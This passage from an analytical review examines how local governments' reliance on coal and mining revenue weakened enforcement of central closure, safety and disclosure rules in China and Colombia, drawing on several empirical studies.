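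Other researchers tried to estimate the unreported coal directly. Pan Weier, who wrote an annual review of the industry, reported a survey that put unreported output from township and village mines at over 100 million tons in 2000. Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua, of the China Energy Research Association, estimated unreported production at 52 million tons in 1998, 225 million in 1999, 260 million in 2000, 175 million in 2001 and 173 million in 2002. Their estimates rose as the campaign's deadline approached, as we would expect if local governments were hiding coal to meet a target. ESMAP cites estimates that township and village mines actually produced about 500 million tons in 2000.

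The table below adds each estimate for 2000 to the official output of small mines and compares the result with 1997. It assumes that all the hidden coal came from small mines and that the 1997 figure was right.

| Estimate | Hidden coal in 2000 (million tons) | Small-mine output in 2000 | Fall since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 0 | 256 | 362 |
| Pan, in China Brief | over 100 | over 356 | under 262 |
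| Sinton, average of 1999 and 2000 | 185 | 441 | 177 |
| ESMAP | 244 | 500 | 118 |
| Liu and Liu, in China Brief | 260 | 516 | 102 |

By these estimates, the cut in small mines' output was between 30% and 70% of what officials claimed. Wright's judgment that the campaign had "some success" seems about right. It may still overstate the campaign's effect, because the coal market was weak and some mines would have produced less even without an order from Beijing.

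The National Bureau of Statistics later corrected part of the record. In February 2006 it raised its figures for China's total energy use, which it measures in tons of coal equivalent:

| Year | Before revision (million tons of coal equivalent) | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,349 | 1,432 |
| 2002 | 1,482 | 1,518 |
| 2003 | 1,709 | 1,750 |
| 2004 | 1,970 | 2,032 |

These totals include oil, gas and hydropower, and the bureau didn't say how much of the increase was coal. China Brief calculates that if all of it was, the revision added about 116 million tons of coal in 2001. That is well below Liu and Liu's estimate of 175 million tons for that year and Pan's of 209 million. The revision also left out 1998 to 2000, the years of the campaign.

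A further correction came in 2015, more than a decade after the campaign ended. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) reports that new Chinese data raised coal use for 2000 to 2013 by up to 14 percent and coal production by up to 7 percent. The revisions don't identify which counties hid coal, so they can't show whether the counties that relied most on coal cheated most.

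The false figures also misled Beijing. The environmental agency used coal statistics to estimate sulfur dioxide emissions, so it struggled to keep its acid rain targets credible when reported coal use suddenly dropped. The government overestimated the coal surplus and pushed exports, which made the later shortage worse.

### The 2005 campaign

By late 2003 China was short of coal. Demand for electricity had grown quickly, prices were high, and township and village mines raised their output by 24 percent that year even though closures and safety stoppages continued. Beijing no longer worried about surplus coal, but miners were still dying in large numbers. The order of August 2005 required local governments to close thousands of small mines over three years and officials to cut their links with mine operators.

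The first results were poor. In January 2006 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, accused local authorities of "faltering determination" in an "urgent directive". According to South China Morning Post's *Beijing demands mine-safety push*, the plan for 2005 had been to close 5,001 unsafe mines. Nine provinces, including Hunan, Heilongjiang, Sichuan and Shanxi, had failed to close even 30 percent of the illegal mines on their lists, and Fujian had closed none. Nationally, only around 40 percent of the pits on the 2005 list had stopped mining by the end of that year, according to a China Daily report on the same document, relayed by China Digital Times.

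This 40 percent refers only to the 5,001 mines on that year's list, of which about 2,000 had stopped work and 3,000 had not. (With China Labour Bulletin's total of 5,243, about 2,100 had stopped.) China had roughly 30,000 coal mines at the time of ESMAP's report, so the list covered about a sixth of them, and the mines that had stopped made up perhaps 7 percent. Hunan's experience after 1999 suggests that some of those would start again.

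The differences between provinces are more informative than the national figure. If nine provinces closed under 30 percent and the country closed 40 percent overall, others must have closed much more. Dependence on coal doesn't clearly explain who lagged. Shanxi mined a quarter of China's coal in 1996, before the campaign distorted the statistics, so it had a lot to lose. Fujian mined less than 1 percent and had no key state mines. Its provincial government had little coal revenue to protect, though a few of its counties may have relied on coal. Its vice governor's warning about the electricity network fits better with a province whose coal all came from smaller mines.

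According to a Brookings review of his book, Wright judged the campaign that began in 2005 more successful than the earlier one, though neither was entirely successful. Wright showed in a later article that mine deaths also fell steeply after 2003. The 40 percent figure covers only the first few months after the August order, so it is a poor basis for judging the whole campaign.

### Deaths in state mines under provincial control

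The most careful statistical work on this period covers the key state mines. In March 1998 Beijing gave these mines to the provinces, along with the taxes they paid and the power to supervise their safety. In February 2001, in an early case of recentralization, it set up the State Administration of Coal Mine Safety and took back the supervision, while the provinces continued to manage the mines.

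Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used the two reforms to test whether local control made mining more dangerous. They began with a model in which a mine can work safely or use a cheaper, more dangerous method that lets it dig more coal. The dangerous method needs the local government's permission, which the mine buys with a bribe. Leaving out the trouble of arranging the bribe, the local government gives its permission when

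s × t × (D − S) + b > q × m × R.

S is the mine's output under the safe method and D is its output under the dangerous one. The tax rate is t, the share of the tax that the local government keeps is s, and the bribe is b. On the right side, q is the chance of an accident, m is the chance that the central government finds out and punishes the official, and R is what the official loses if punished. The right side is another version of p × F in the decision rule.

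The model predicts more deaths when the local government keeps a larger share of the tax, and fewer when the press makes accidents harder to hide. It also predicts more deaths when officials and managers can trust each other, because bribery depends on trust when courts won't enforce the deal.

Jia and Nie tested this with data on 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. Each province has a vice governor responsible for safety, and they traced the careers of all 71 who held the post. They assumed that a vice governor who was a native of the province would find it easier to collude with mine managers, and they compared how death rates changed in provinces with and without a native vice governor. This is a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in places a reform affected with changes in places it did not. Here the reform reached every province, so the comparison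 depends on its effect being stronger in some than in others.

From 1998 to 2000, key state mines had about 1.0 to 1.3 more deaths per million tons of coal than in the other years. The average across all years was 2.45. Most of the increase was in provinces with native vice governors, where the rate rose by another four to five deaths per million tons. Zhejiang, which mined less than a million tons in 1998, had an exceptionally high rate that year. Excluding Zhejiang, the extra deaths in provinces with native vice governors came to about 3.2 per million tons in 1998, 2.0 in 1999 and 3.6 in 2000. The difference was small before 1998 and close to zero in 2001, after Beijing had taken back supervision.

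The result held up when Jia and Nie counted deaths instead of deaths per ton, and when they compared the same vice governor in different years. It also held when they left out vice governors who had replaced demoted officials, since Beijing might have sent them in because the province was already dangerous. Results for the number of accidents were less precise, partly because the data had gaps. Provinces may have hidden more deaths while they supervised themselves, but that would make the true increase larger than the measured one.

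The average increase in the death rate is weaker evidence than the difference between provinces, because other nationwide changes from 1998 to 2000 could have contributed to it. State mines, for example, had to cap production and cut costs in those years but were not free to lay off workers, and they may have spent less on safety. When Jia and Nie looked only at 1998 to 2005, the average death rate was still higher under provincial supervision, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. National policies explain less well why deaths rose so much more where the vice governor was a native of the province.

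Jia and Nie's evidence on the press is also weak. Provinces that published more newspapers per person had fewer deaths, and Jia and Nie suggested that even state-owned papers help Beijing monitor local officials. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed each province its own trend over time, and they called their measure very rough. The abstract of the journal version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), doesn't mention newspapers. It says decentralization "is correlated with" higher death rates and that the increase was larger where the regulator came from the area.

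This study measures officials' ties to a province, not how much the province's budget relied on coal. Its model includes both tax revenue and bribes, and either can change the outcome. Every province received the taxes and the supervisory powers in the same month, so their effects can't be separated in the data. A native vice governor might also have been lenient with the mines to protect his home province's revenue, without taking any money himself.

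Jia and Nie describe the return of safety supervision to the center in 2001 but don't mention the taxes going back with it. If the provinces kept the taxes, the extra deaths disappeared while the revenue motive remained. That would suggest that the center can reduce the harm done by local dependence on coal revenue without ending that dependence, at least in large mines that it can find and visit.

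### Other explanations for weak enforcement

Several of these sources name revenue as a motive, but none isolates its effect. ESMAP gives coal's share of revenue in a few counties and reports that closures often failed, but it doesn't compare counties that relied more on coal with those that relied less. China Brief states the tax motive without testing it. Zhuang and Zhang do make that comparison between counties, but they measure spending rather than closures. They found that counties with more coal spent a larger share of their budgets on administration and a smaller share on education, health and other social services, which suggests that coal money was especially useful to the officials who decided whether mines stayed open. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare coal's share of each county's budget before 1998 with independent evidence on which mines closed.

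High coal prices were probably not the main cause of weak enforcement in 2005. They may have contributed, because a boom gives everyone in the coalition Wright describes more to lose from closures, not only the county treasury. But local governments also hid a great deal of coal during the 1998 campaign, when prices were low most of the time. And if prices had been the main cause, the campaign that began in 2005 should have gone worse than the earlier one, whereas Wright thought it went better.

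A shortage of inspectors explains part of the failure. One safety office in Shandong had ten staff to supervise 346 mines, 253 of which belonged to townships and villages. ESMAP thought small mines needed a visit every week, which would have meant at least 25 visits a week for each member of staff. Some counties had far more staff. Qingxu's work safety bureau had 57 for 29 mines, but it funded its safety work largely from mine fees, and ESMAP worried that its finances were too closely tied to those of the mines. More inspectors funded this way would not have made the county more willing to close a mine. A separate problem was that the central safety agency recruited inspectors mainly from the mining areas they would supervise.

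Bribery could produce the same pattern as dependence on revenue, since coal-rich counties offer officials both. In the first nine months of 2006, prosecutors charged seven directors at coal mine safety offices in Shanxi with corruption. Shanxi also introduced a fine of one million yuan for each miner killed, payable to the local government. According to China Brief, this made accidents a source of income for the authorities and gave mine owners a stronger reason to pay families to keep quiet.

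Miners' need for work mattered more in some places than in others. Brookings retells a story from Wright's book about a village in Hebei province where 40 bachelors were too poor to marry until a coal mine gave them jobs. An official there could have kept a mine open for their sake, even if it paid no tax. In Xiliangquan, where most miners came from other provinces, the more likely motive for keeping mines open was the village's own income. National totals of mines or tons don't distinguish between these two motives.

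Mergers come closest to showing whether local governments protected small mines for revenue or for jobs. At Tianchi in Heshun county, a large state company from Shandong planned to replace three small mines with one modern mine. ESMAP expected the new mine to employ 650 people and yield about 29 million yuan a year in local taxes, equal to half of the county's income in 2002. County officials supported the project, as we would expect if they had wanted small mines mainly for the taxes, since the merger would replace that revenue and perhaps increase it. But the new jobs were also better paid, and one favorable case can't show that taxes were the reason for their support.

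Wang Lijie, a professor at the China University of Mining and Technology who worked on the case studies, told a workshop that small mines operated in disorder mainly because local governments supported them. He said small mines provided 70 percent of the fiscal income of the two counties he had studied. He thought mergers could work in many places, but only if local governments were involved, and that the hardest part would be finding a way to share some of the profit with them.

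## Studies that measure the effect of local dependence, 2008 to 2022

Accounts of the coal closures cite local revenue as a motive but don't measure how much it mattered. Four later studies, two from China and two from Colombia, come closer to measuring this. Each compares many local governments, and most of their evidence comes from sources those governments would find hard to falsify, such as scores from outside groups or satellite images. However, the studies define dependence in different ways, and one doesn't measure it at all.

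### Pollution records in 113 Chinese cities

In April 2007 China's State Council issued rules requiring government departments to publish certain information and to answer requests for more. The national environmental agency, which had long struggled to get local governments to follow its policies, issued its own rules for pollution data. From May 2008, cities had to publish information including the names of firms that broke pollution standards, the fines collected and the results of complaint investigations.

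A disclosure rule raises p, the chance that someone outside the city learns that officials are tolerating violations. A city that wants to protect its factories therefore has a reason to ignore the rule, even though the rule does not itself restrict them.

*Transparent Authoritarianism?*, an early draft of a 2014 article by Lorentzen, Landry and Yasuda, examines which cities obeyed. It uses scores from two environmental groups, China's Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs and the American Natural Resources Defense Council. The groups rated 113 cities on how fully and promptly they published information in the first year, and staff wrote and telephoned to see whether the cities answered requests. The groups estimated that a city doing the legal minimum would score about 63 out of 100, and only Ningbo, Hefei and Fuzhou scored higher. The average was 31, and Jilin and Xining came last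 with 10.2.

Lorentzen and his co-authors measured dependence as the number of people who worked for a city's largest industrial firm in 1999, divided by the city's population. They then compared the 113 cities, holding city finances constant. In a city a quarter of the way up the ranking by dependence, the largest firm employed 0.5 percent of the population, and in a city three quarters of the way up, it employed 3.2 percent. The second city would score 5.4 points lower than the first, a difference of about a sixth of the average score. The result was similar when they measured the firm by its capital or its sales relative to the city's economy.

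Industry's share of the local economy did not clearly predict a city's score, and neither did the share of services, the share of natural resources or sulfur dioxide pollution. According to its abstract, the published article by Lorentzen and his co-authors used satellite measurements of pollution to avoid official figures, and again found that more industrial or more polluted cities were no slower to comply. Cities dominated by large industrial firms did lag, and the effect appeared strongest where the largest firm was in a highly polluting industry.

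Suppose two cities each get half their output from industry, one from 200 factories of similar size and the other from a single steelworks. Although both depend equally on industry, the study suggests that the city with the steelworks would withhold more data. Lorentzen and colleagues think this is because a dominant firm can put more pressure on officials. Its managers can lobby without organizing 200 owners, each of whom might leave the work to others, and they are likely to be important in the local Communist Party. Similarly, American coal states enforced the mining act less strictly as coal production became concentrated in fewer firms.

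Officials' fear of economic loss could also explain the result. A disclosure rule is unlikely to make 200 factories leave at once, but one steelworks might cut back or move some of its work elsewhere. The study therefore separates general dependence on industry from dependence on one firm, but it doesn't separate a firm's political influence from the damage it could do by leaving.

A city whose own revenue covered 60 percent of its spending also scored almost nine points lower than a similar city whose revenue covered 92 percent. Lorentzen and colleagues attribute this to cost, because a city needs staff, records and a website before it can publish anything. In a separate survey of Chinese officials studying abroad, 30 percent said they lacked the money or staff to answer information requests. But a city short of money also has more reason to avoid upsetting the firms that pay its taxes,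 and the data don't show whether such cities published less because they lacked money or because they feared upsetting those firms.

The study's main weakness is that it compares different cities at a single point in time, so some other feature of company towns could explain their secrecy. The employment figures date from 1999, so the new rules can't have caused them. But Chinese state firms then laid off workers in large numbers, and a city's largest employer in 1999 may have mattered much less by 2008. The measure may partly reflect which cities the planned economy had built around one factory. The finding about highly polluting firms weakens this concern, because if that legacy alone explained the secrecy, cities would have been as secretive about a textile mill as about a smelter.

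The 113 cities were also larger, averaging 2.1 million people against 0.8 million in the cities left out. Lorentzen and colleagues tested whether this selection distorted the results and found no sign that it did after accounting for city finances. Still, the places most dependent on a single mine or mill are often small, so the study provides little evidence about them.

### Provincial approval of coal power plants

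The Chinese cities had a duty they could neglect. Coal power shows what provinces did when Beijing handed them the decision itself.

Building a coal power plant in China in the early 2010s was close to risk-free. The government set one wholesale electricity price for all the coal plants in a province, usually high enough to leave a profit, and divided generating hours among them roughly equally. A new plant therefore got its share of the hours even if the province didn't need it, and its investors could ignore the cost to the other plants, which ran less. One plant manager said that if his company did not build, another would.

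The need for approval was the main constraint on building coal-fired plants. Until November 2014 only the central government could approve one, and getting the permits sometimes took years. Beijing then gave this power to the provinces to make it easier to do business, and the average approval time fell by more than half.

Ren, Branstetter and colleagues (2019), in *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*, collected records of 313 approvals from June 2013 to March 2016 in 30 provinces, including large cities and regions of the same rank. They drew the records from government and company websites and news reports, and checked them against a Greenpeace list. In the 17 months before the transfer, the central government and provinces approved 56 projects totaling about 57 gigawatts (GW). In the 17 months after it, they approved 253 projects totaling about 240 GW. Approvals rose from about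 three large plants a month to about 15, with an average size of a little under 1 GW.

The raw totals rose more than fourfold. Part of the increase was unrelated to provincial control, because coal prices had been falling since 2012 while electricity prices lagged behind, making each plant more profitable. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for profit margins and the operating hours of existing plants, approved capacity was about three times as high under provincial control.

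The study measures dependence by a province's average coal output over the previous 12 months. A new power plant in a coal province helps the province's economy through both its construction and its purchases of local coal. Provincial leaders whose promotion depended on economic growth had reason to value both. Large coal industries may also have lobbied for more plants.

After the transfer, each additional million tons of coal that a province mined per month went with about 15 megawatts (MW) more approved capacity per month. An average province mined about 10 million tons a month in 2015, so the estimate for the whole country is

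10 × 15 MW × 30 provinces × 12 months = 54,000 MW, or 54 GW.

This is about a quarter of the coal power capacity that China approved that year. Before the transfer, Ren and colleagues found no clear link between a province's coal output and the capacity approved there. The coal provinces presumably wanted power plants then too, but they didn't decide on approvals. The peer-reviewed version, *Why has China overinvested in coal power?* (2021), reports the same threefold increase and 54 GW.

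The main weakness is that every province received the new power in the same month. The threefold increase therefore comes from comparing before and after the change, with no province still under the old system as a control. If companies already had applications waiting in Beijing, some of the increase may have come from provinces clearing that backlog, and would have faded once they finished.

The comparison between provinces is more convincing, because a national backlog or a fall in coal prices would have affected provinces with little coal too. But coal provinces may simply be sensible places to build coal plants, particularly if they can sell the electricity to other provinces. The 54 GW figure also depends on a few provinces. The calculation assumes that a ton of coal had the same effect in a province that mined almost 90 million tons a month as in one that mined five million.

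These approvals were lawful. Beijing wanted cleaner energy in general, but it had just given provinces the power to decide on each plant. When the coal bureau in Ordos raised a mine's permitted capacity without any technical improvement, it was helping the mine escape a closure order. A province that approved a power plant in 2015 faced no such order. The study therefore shows how permissive provinces were when they had discretion, but not how many would have defied a ban.

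Lax permitting can do a lot of damage even when nobody bribes an inspector or falsifies a report. In 2016, the country had far more generating capacity than it needed, and grid operators turned away 17 percent of the available wind power and almost 20 percent of the available solar power. A licensing rule can fail in the same way if the central government writes it but a province that gains from each new license decides who gets one.

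Beijing reversed course in March 2016 and over the next two years issued orders that canceled or suspended coal power projects with up to 90 GW of capacity, equal to more than a third of the capacity approved in the 17 months after the transfer. It had time to act because a large coal unit takes about two years to build. A late order would have been much less useful against a small mine, which can start digging again within weeks.

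### Royalties and illegal mining in Colombia

In China, counties earned money from the small-scale coal mining that Beijing wanted to stop. In Colombia, by contrast, the government shared revenue from legal mining with the municipalities where the mines were, while illegal mines typically evaded taxes altogether. A mine there is legal only if it holds a title in the national mining registry.

About 82 percent of the mined area in Colombia is not covered by a mining title. Under a 2001 law, municipal governments must suspend untitled mining. If it continues, they must tell the national authorities, who can seize or destroy the machinery and start a prosecution. Enforcement is delegated to local governments much as it is in China, but Colombian municipalities have a financial reason to want mines to be legal.

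The national government weakened that reason when it reformed the royalties law and reduced the share of mining revenue that went back to mining municipalities. PDEL's project summary, *Local Incentives and Illegal Mining*, says that the reform "dramatically lowered" what local governments received from legal mines. In *Local incentives and national tax evasion*, Saavedra and Romero (2017) used the reform to test whether the money had affected enforcement. Dependence here is measured by the share of lawful mining revenue that a municipality keeps.

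Saavedra and Romero trained a computer model to recognize mines in satellite images, then compared the locations with the official map of mining titles. They counted mines outside a title as illegal. This measure did not rely on what mayors reported. In a test, 79% of the 30-meter squares that the model labeled as mined had been mined.

A difference-in-differences comparison with Peru, where the reform did not apply, found that the illegal share of the mined area rose by 4.47 percentage points more in Colombia than in Peru. The later journal article, *Local incentives and national tax evasion* (2021), also reports that illegal mining increased when municipalities kept a smaller share.

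Their explanation is that the reform made mayors cheaper to bribe. Suppose a mine would owe royalties R if it were legal, and the municipality would get a share s of them. A mayor cares about money in the town treasury, but less than about money in his own pocket, so he values each peso in the treasury at w, a fraction of a peso. He reports the mine if the royalties are worth more to him than the bribe b:

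w × s × R > b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 100 and w is 0.2. If the municipality keeps half the royalties, the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so the mayor turns down a bribe of 5. If the reform cuts the municipality's share to a tenth of the royalties, the left side falls to 2 and the same bribe succeeds, even though the mine is no more profitable and the mayor no more dishonest than before.

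In the decision rule for coal counties, revenue increased L, the local loss from closing a mine. In Colombia, closing an illegal mine cost the town treasury nothing and could bring in money if a titled mine replaced it. A town that received a larger share of legal mining revenue therefore had more reason to enforce the law, though the workers and bribes to the mayor could still give it reasons not to.

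Revenue from an industry can therefore lead a local government to enforce central restrictions or to resist them, depending on which operators pay. Chinese counties collected fees from small mines that Beijing considered unlawful, which led them to protect those mines. A Colombian mayor who relied on royalties from titled mines would have had reason to act against untitled ones, but probably would have resisted a national ban that closed both. Taxes on licensed cannabis shops similarly give American states a reason to pursue unlicensed sellers and a reason to ignore the federal ban on all sellers.

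This also makes it risky to measure dependence as one number. A researcher who knew only that mining supplied 30 percent of a town's budget could not tell whether to expect more enforcement or less, because that depends on whether the restriction falls on the part of the industry that funds the town.

The comparison with Peru is the main weakness. If illegal mining in Peru grew more slowly for unrelated reasons, such as a crackdown there, the study would wrongly attribute the difference to Colombia's reform. The outcome is also illegal mining's share of the total mined area, which can rise when legal mines shrink, even if illegal mining doesn't grow. The role of bribes is inferred, since satellite images can't show them. Mayors who had lost much of their mining revenue might instead have had less money to inspect mines.

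Timing also complicates the argument. A suspended mine needs a title before it can operate legally, and titles take time to obtain, so a mayor who reports a mine today might see no royalties before he leaves office. The effect of the reform suggests that mayors cared about the revenue, but it would be easier to interpret if the study showed illegal mines gaining titles where the municipal share was high.

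The reform's aim was reasonable, since governments often move tax revenue from richer areas to poorer ones. The journal article presents the result as a problem with such transfers. Taking mining revenue from mining towns to help other places also gives those towns less reason to report what happens in their hills.

### Telling officials where the mines are

The principal-agent problem involves both money and information. Saavedra later tested the information side with a randomized trial, which assigns a treatment by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike on average. It is the only one of the four studies in which the researcher created the difference between local governments.

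Saavedra (2022), in *Technology and State Capacity*, divided 842 Colombian municipalities into four groups. In 200, he sent the mayor a letter with the locations of five suspected mines in the municipality. In another 200, he sent the locations to the national government, through the Air Force, which provides surveillance for operations against illegal mining. In a third 200, he sent them to both, and neither learned that the other had them. In the remaining 242, he told nobody. The letters went out in September 2017, February 2019 and August 2021.

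Each letter was a formal information request on the letterhead of the Universidad del Rosario, a well-known university in Bogotá, and asked the recipient whether there was mining at each place. The locations came from the satellite model, and Saavedra had not checked them beforehand. Some turned out to be legal mines, and some were not mines at all.

He used maps of gold mining that experts had prepared for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. For each grid square one kilometer wide, he measured the share of the gold-mined area that lay outside a mining title. He then compared the change in each group with the change where nobody had received a letter. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

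| Who received the locations | In the squares named in the letters | In the neighboring squares | Elsewhere in the municipality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor only | −10.1 | −11.8 | +6.2 |
| Air Force only | −15.4 | −15.7 | +2.7 |
| Both | −8.1 | −11.7 | +5.3 |

Illegal mining fell equally in the named squares and the squares around them, perhaps because officials who visited one site saw the next, or because the same people owned both. It rose farther away. The letters reduced illegal mining by 7 percent overall, and would have reduced it by 11 percent without this displacement.

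The fall in the named squares was largest where only the Air Force received the letter. That would fit the idea that national officials enforce more willingly than local ones, but the differences between the three groups were too uncertain to show this. The clearest difference was between "Air Force only" and "both", and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

Telling both authorities did no better than telling one, but the letters didn't mention the other recipient, so a mayor in the third group had no more reason to fear the Air Force than a mayor in the first. The trial therefore did not test what mayors do when they know that the national government is looking at the same five places, the knowledge that raises p in the decision rule.

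The replies to the letters are better evidence of local interests than the mining figures are. In 2017 about 40 percent of the municipalities sent verifications. Others replied that they lacked the resources to check, and a couple said armed groups made the sites unreachable. Students then checked every location against detailed images, without knowing the officials' answers.

When the model flagged a mine that didn't exist, local officials correctly reported that there was no mine 98 percent of the time. When there was a mine, they confirmed it only 27 percent of the time. The 98 percent doesn't show that anyone investigated, because an official who wrote "no mine" on every line without checking would also be right about every false alarm.

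The comparison between legal and illegal mines is better evidence. Local officials were about 15 percentage points less likely to answer accurately about an illegal mine than about a legal one, even when Saavedra compared answers from the same official. The Air Force's answers showed no clear gap of this kind within a municipality. Saavedra tested whether illegal mines were harder to know about because they were newer or farther from the town hall, and whether officials grew tired as they went down the list, but none of these explained the gap.

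Saavedra thinks officials may be colluding with illegal miners. Mayors may have kept quiet about illegal mines because they were bribed, but an honest, negligent mayor could also have kept quiet, because confirming a mine meant admitting in writing that he had failed in his duty to suspend it. A mayor who feared an armed group might have kept quiet too.

The letters reduced illegal mining even though officials denied much of what was in them. The economist Gabriel Englander argues in the World Bank's *Failing and succeeding at reducing illegal extraction with information* that mayors reacted mainly to the discovery that someone could see mines from above. Letters with more accurate locations did not reduce illegal mining noticeably more, and the estimated fall in the named squares was almost ten percentage points even for a letter with five wrong locations. A mayor who received such a letter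 still learned that satellites could expose the real mines. By this reasoning, China's automated pollution monitors would influence officials in a similar way.

Some mayors did act on the letters. Illegal mining in the named squares fell by a further 18 points where the mayor had answered accurately. In a September 2021 survey, municipalities whose mayors had received letters reported about twice as many complaints about illegal mining as other municipalities, and more joint investigations with the mining authority. Most of the increase in complaints could be due to Saavedra's third letter, which fell within the two months the question covered and which he expected mayors to count as a complaint. Reported mine closures also rose, but the increase could be due to chance, and there was no clear change in cases with the police.

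The trial also gives some evidence on what towns lose when mines close. Saavedra found no significant increase in poverty or child labor where he sent letters, and around 80 percent of mayors said that workers from a closed mine move to other jobs or migrate. But with a net reduction of 7 percent, few towns can have lost many mines, so any harm would have been hard to detect.

The main weakness is that the mining results come from few places. Only about 15 percent of the municipalities had gold mines, and the detailed estimates come from 110 of them, split into four groups. Before the letters, 81 percent of the gold-mined area was illegal in the group that received none, compared with 92 percent in the "Air Force only" group. That gap could easily be chance, but a group that starts unusually high tends to fall somewhat on its own, and the "Air Force only" group fell the most. The mining data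 also end in 2019, so they reflect only the first two letters.

When Saavedra registered the trial in early September 2017 (*Illegal activity's response to revealing its existence*, Saavedra 2017), he planned to use a broader measure, following all illegal mining with the satellite model. The expert maps are more accurate, but they cover only gold, which accounts for about two thirds of the country's open-pit mining area. He had also asked whether miners would move to neighboring municipalities that got no letters. The published estimates measure movement within a municipality. If some miners crossed into the comparison group, the letters would look more effective than they were.

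Better information may help less in other settings. Englander reports that he has repeatedly failed to find that it has an effect on illegal fishing. For information to help, officials have to receive it, be willing to act on it and have the means to act. Saavedra made sure officials received it by writing to them directly. The Air Force struggled with the means to act. It verified locations in 2017, but the official in charge then left, and it did not check the 2,000 locations in either of the later rounds. The model's predictions have been public since September 2021, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Examining the Response to Revealing the Existence of Illegal Mining in Colombia*, but someone still has to send soldiers to act on them.

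### Which measure of dependence predicted what

The trial did not measure how much each municipality depended on mining, so it can't show whether the towns that most needed the mines were the ones that denied them. The other three studies each measured something different.

| Measure | Study | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's workers as a share of city population | Lorentzen and colleagues | Less disclosure of pollution data |
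| Industry's share of city output | Lorentzen and colleagues | No clear difference in disclosure |
| City revenue as a share of city spending | Lorentzen and colleagues | More disclosure when the share was higher |
| Provincial coal output | Ren and colleagues | More approvals of coal power, but only once provinces controlled them |
| Local share of lawful mining revenue | Saavedra and Romero | Less illegal mining when the share was higher |

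None of these studies measures the share of a government's revenue that comes from the restricted industry, the figure that the coal counties around Lüliang made famous. Such revenue may plausibly weaken enforcement, and the case studies support this, but the studies in this section don't test it directly. The only one that isolates a revenue effect found that more local revenue was associated with better enforcement, because the revenue came from the lawful side of the industry.

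The evidence on large employers is more consistent. American regulators took fewer actions against steel plants that were large relative to the local workforce, and Chinese cities with one dominant firm published less about pollution. Both effects were moderate. Both studies measured jobs, so a firm that pays a lot of tax but employs few people might not get the same protection.

A province's coal output made no clear difference to coal power approvals while Beijing made the decisions, but it made a large difference once the province did. Similarly, Jia and Nie found that deaths in state mines rose under provincial supervision and fell back when it ended. Local dependence seems to do the most harm where the local government also has the power to approve or inspect.

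## How Beijing tightened its control of local enforcement, 2003 to 2022

In a 2022 article in *The China Quarterly*, Tim Wright, who had described Beijing's struggle to close small mines in the late 1990s, compared China's official coal-mining death rates in 2003–2005 with those in 2014–2016. The national rate fell by about 94 percent, and every province's rate fell by around 60 percent or more.

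A county can make its mines safer without closing the ones Beijing wants closed, so a fall in deaths does not show that it obeyed a closure order. But safety rules are also central restrictions, and local governments had to enforce them against mines that funded them. In 2005 many seemed unwilling to. Over the next decade the central government set limits on accident deaths, punished officials, pushed small mines into large companies, took control of pollution readings and sent its own inspectors to the provinces. From 2016 it also paid for closures.

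### How much of the fall in deaths was real

A simple calculation supports Wright's view that false figures can't explain all of the improvement. It assumes that officials reported every death in 2003–2005. If the mines then became no safer, officials ten years later would have had to hide 94 of every 100 deaths to produce the reported fall. If the true death rate halved, they would still have had to hide 88. Concealment on that scale seems implausible, because large explosions attract reporters and families demand compensation. The argument is weaker for a province at the bottom of Wright's range, where hiding 60 of every 100 deaths could explain the whole fall.

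Closing small mines would have lowered the national death rate per ton of coal even if no single mine became safer. In 2005 the larger, state-run mines produced 64 percent of the coal but had 26 percent of the deaths. If they had produced all the coal at the same death rate, there would have been about 41 deaths for every 100 that occurred (26 ÷ 0.64), a drop of about 59 percent.

The official rate fell much further, to about 6 percent of its earlier level. If the figures are roughly right, the larger mines must also have become about 85 percent safer. The economic growth and labor market changes that Wright also credits could explain part of that improvement, and they don't depend on enforcement by county officials. Miners who can find other work are freer to leave dangerous mines, and owners who have to pay higher wages have more reason to buy machines that reduce the number of people underground.

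### Death quotas and the punishment of officials

In 2004, governments began to set annual targets for accident deaths. Each province received a ceiling, and officials who exceeded it damaged their chances of promotion, but they could largely decide how to stay under it. These ceilings were easier for Beijing to enforce than closure orders, because the number of deaths is harder to hide than which of thousands of mines are still running.

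A ceiling on deaths gives officials strong incentives near the limit and weak ones elsewhere. In a county with a ceiling of 20, an official faces no penalty for the twentieth death but may lose a promotion over the twenty-first. If the county reaches 20 in October, he can stop the mines until January or hide the next death. If it has already reached 30, he has little reason to do either.

In a 2017 article, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found a sharp break in reported deaths at these ceilings in each category of accidental death, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers. They also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives of their own. Some of that larger fall may reflect better concealment, but Wright's 94 percent is too large for concealment to explain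 most of it.

Beijing also increased the penalties senior officials faced for disasters. In September 2008 a waste dam at an illegal iron mine in Shanxi collapsed and killed more than 250 people, and the province's governor, Meng Xuenong, resigned within a week. In the decision rule, this raises F, the penalty for being caught. But it also gives officials more reason to lower p, the chance of being caught, for instance by helping a mine owner move bodies to another province. Heavier punishment therefore works best for accidents too large to hide, and worst for the small ones that made up most of the concealed cases in 2006.

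### Merging small mines into large companies

Fewer mines are easier to monitor. By official count, China had about 5,800 coal mines at the end of 2018, down from 74,000 in 1997. Shanxi made one of the largest cuts, merging about 2,600 mines into roughly 1,050 between 2008 and 2010. An office as short-staffed as Shandong's could never visit hundreds of mines every week, but it might manage a few dozen large ones.

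Mergers also make the threat of closure stronger. The owner of a small pit can abandon it and dig another, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of yuan on shafts and machinery can't. A merger can also leave the local government with a taxpayer, as county officials in Heshun expected when they backed the Tianchi project. In the decision rule, a merger raises p and F and lowers the local loss L.

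A merger can remove a small mine from the records without stopping its coal production. *Resourceful Bureaucrats* (Zipp, 2022) reports that after 2018, mines in Shanxi that had closed either reopened or became part of existing coal conglomerates, which rehired workers. Some of these mines may have been safer under new owners, but if the aim was to cut coal production, the mergers undid the closures.

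### Automatic air monitors

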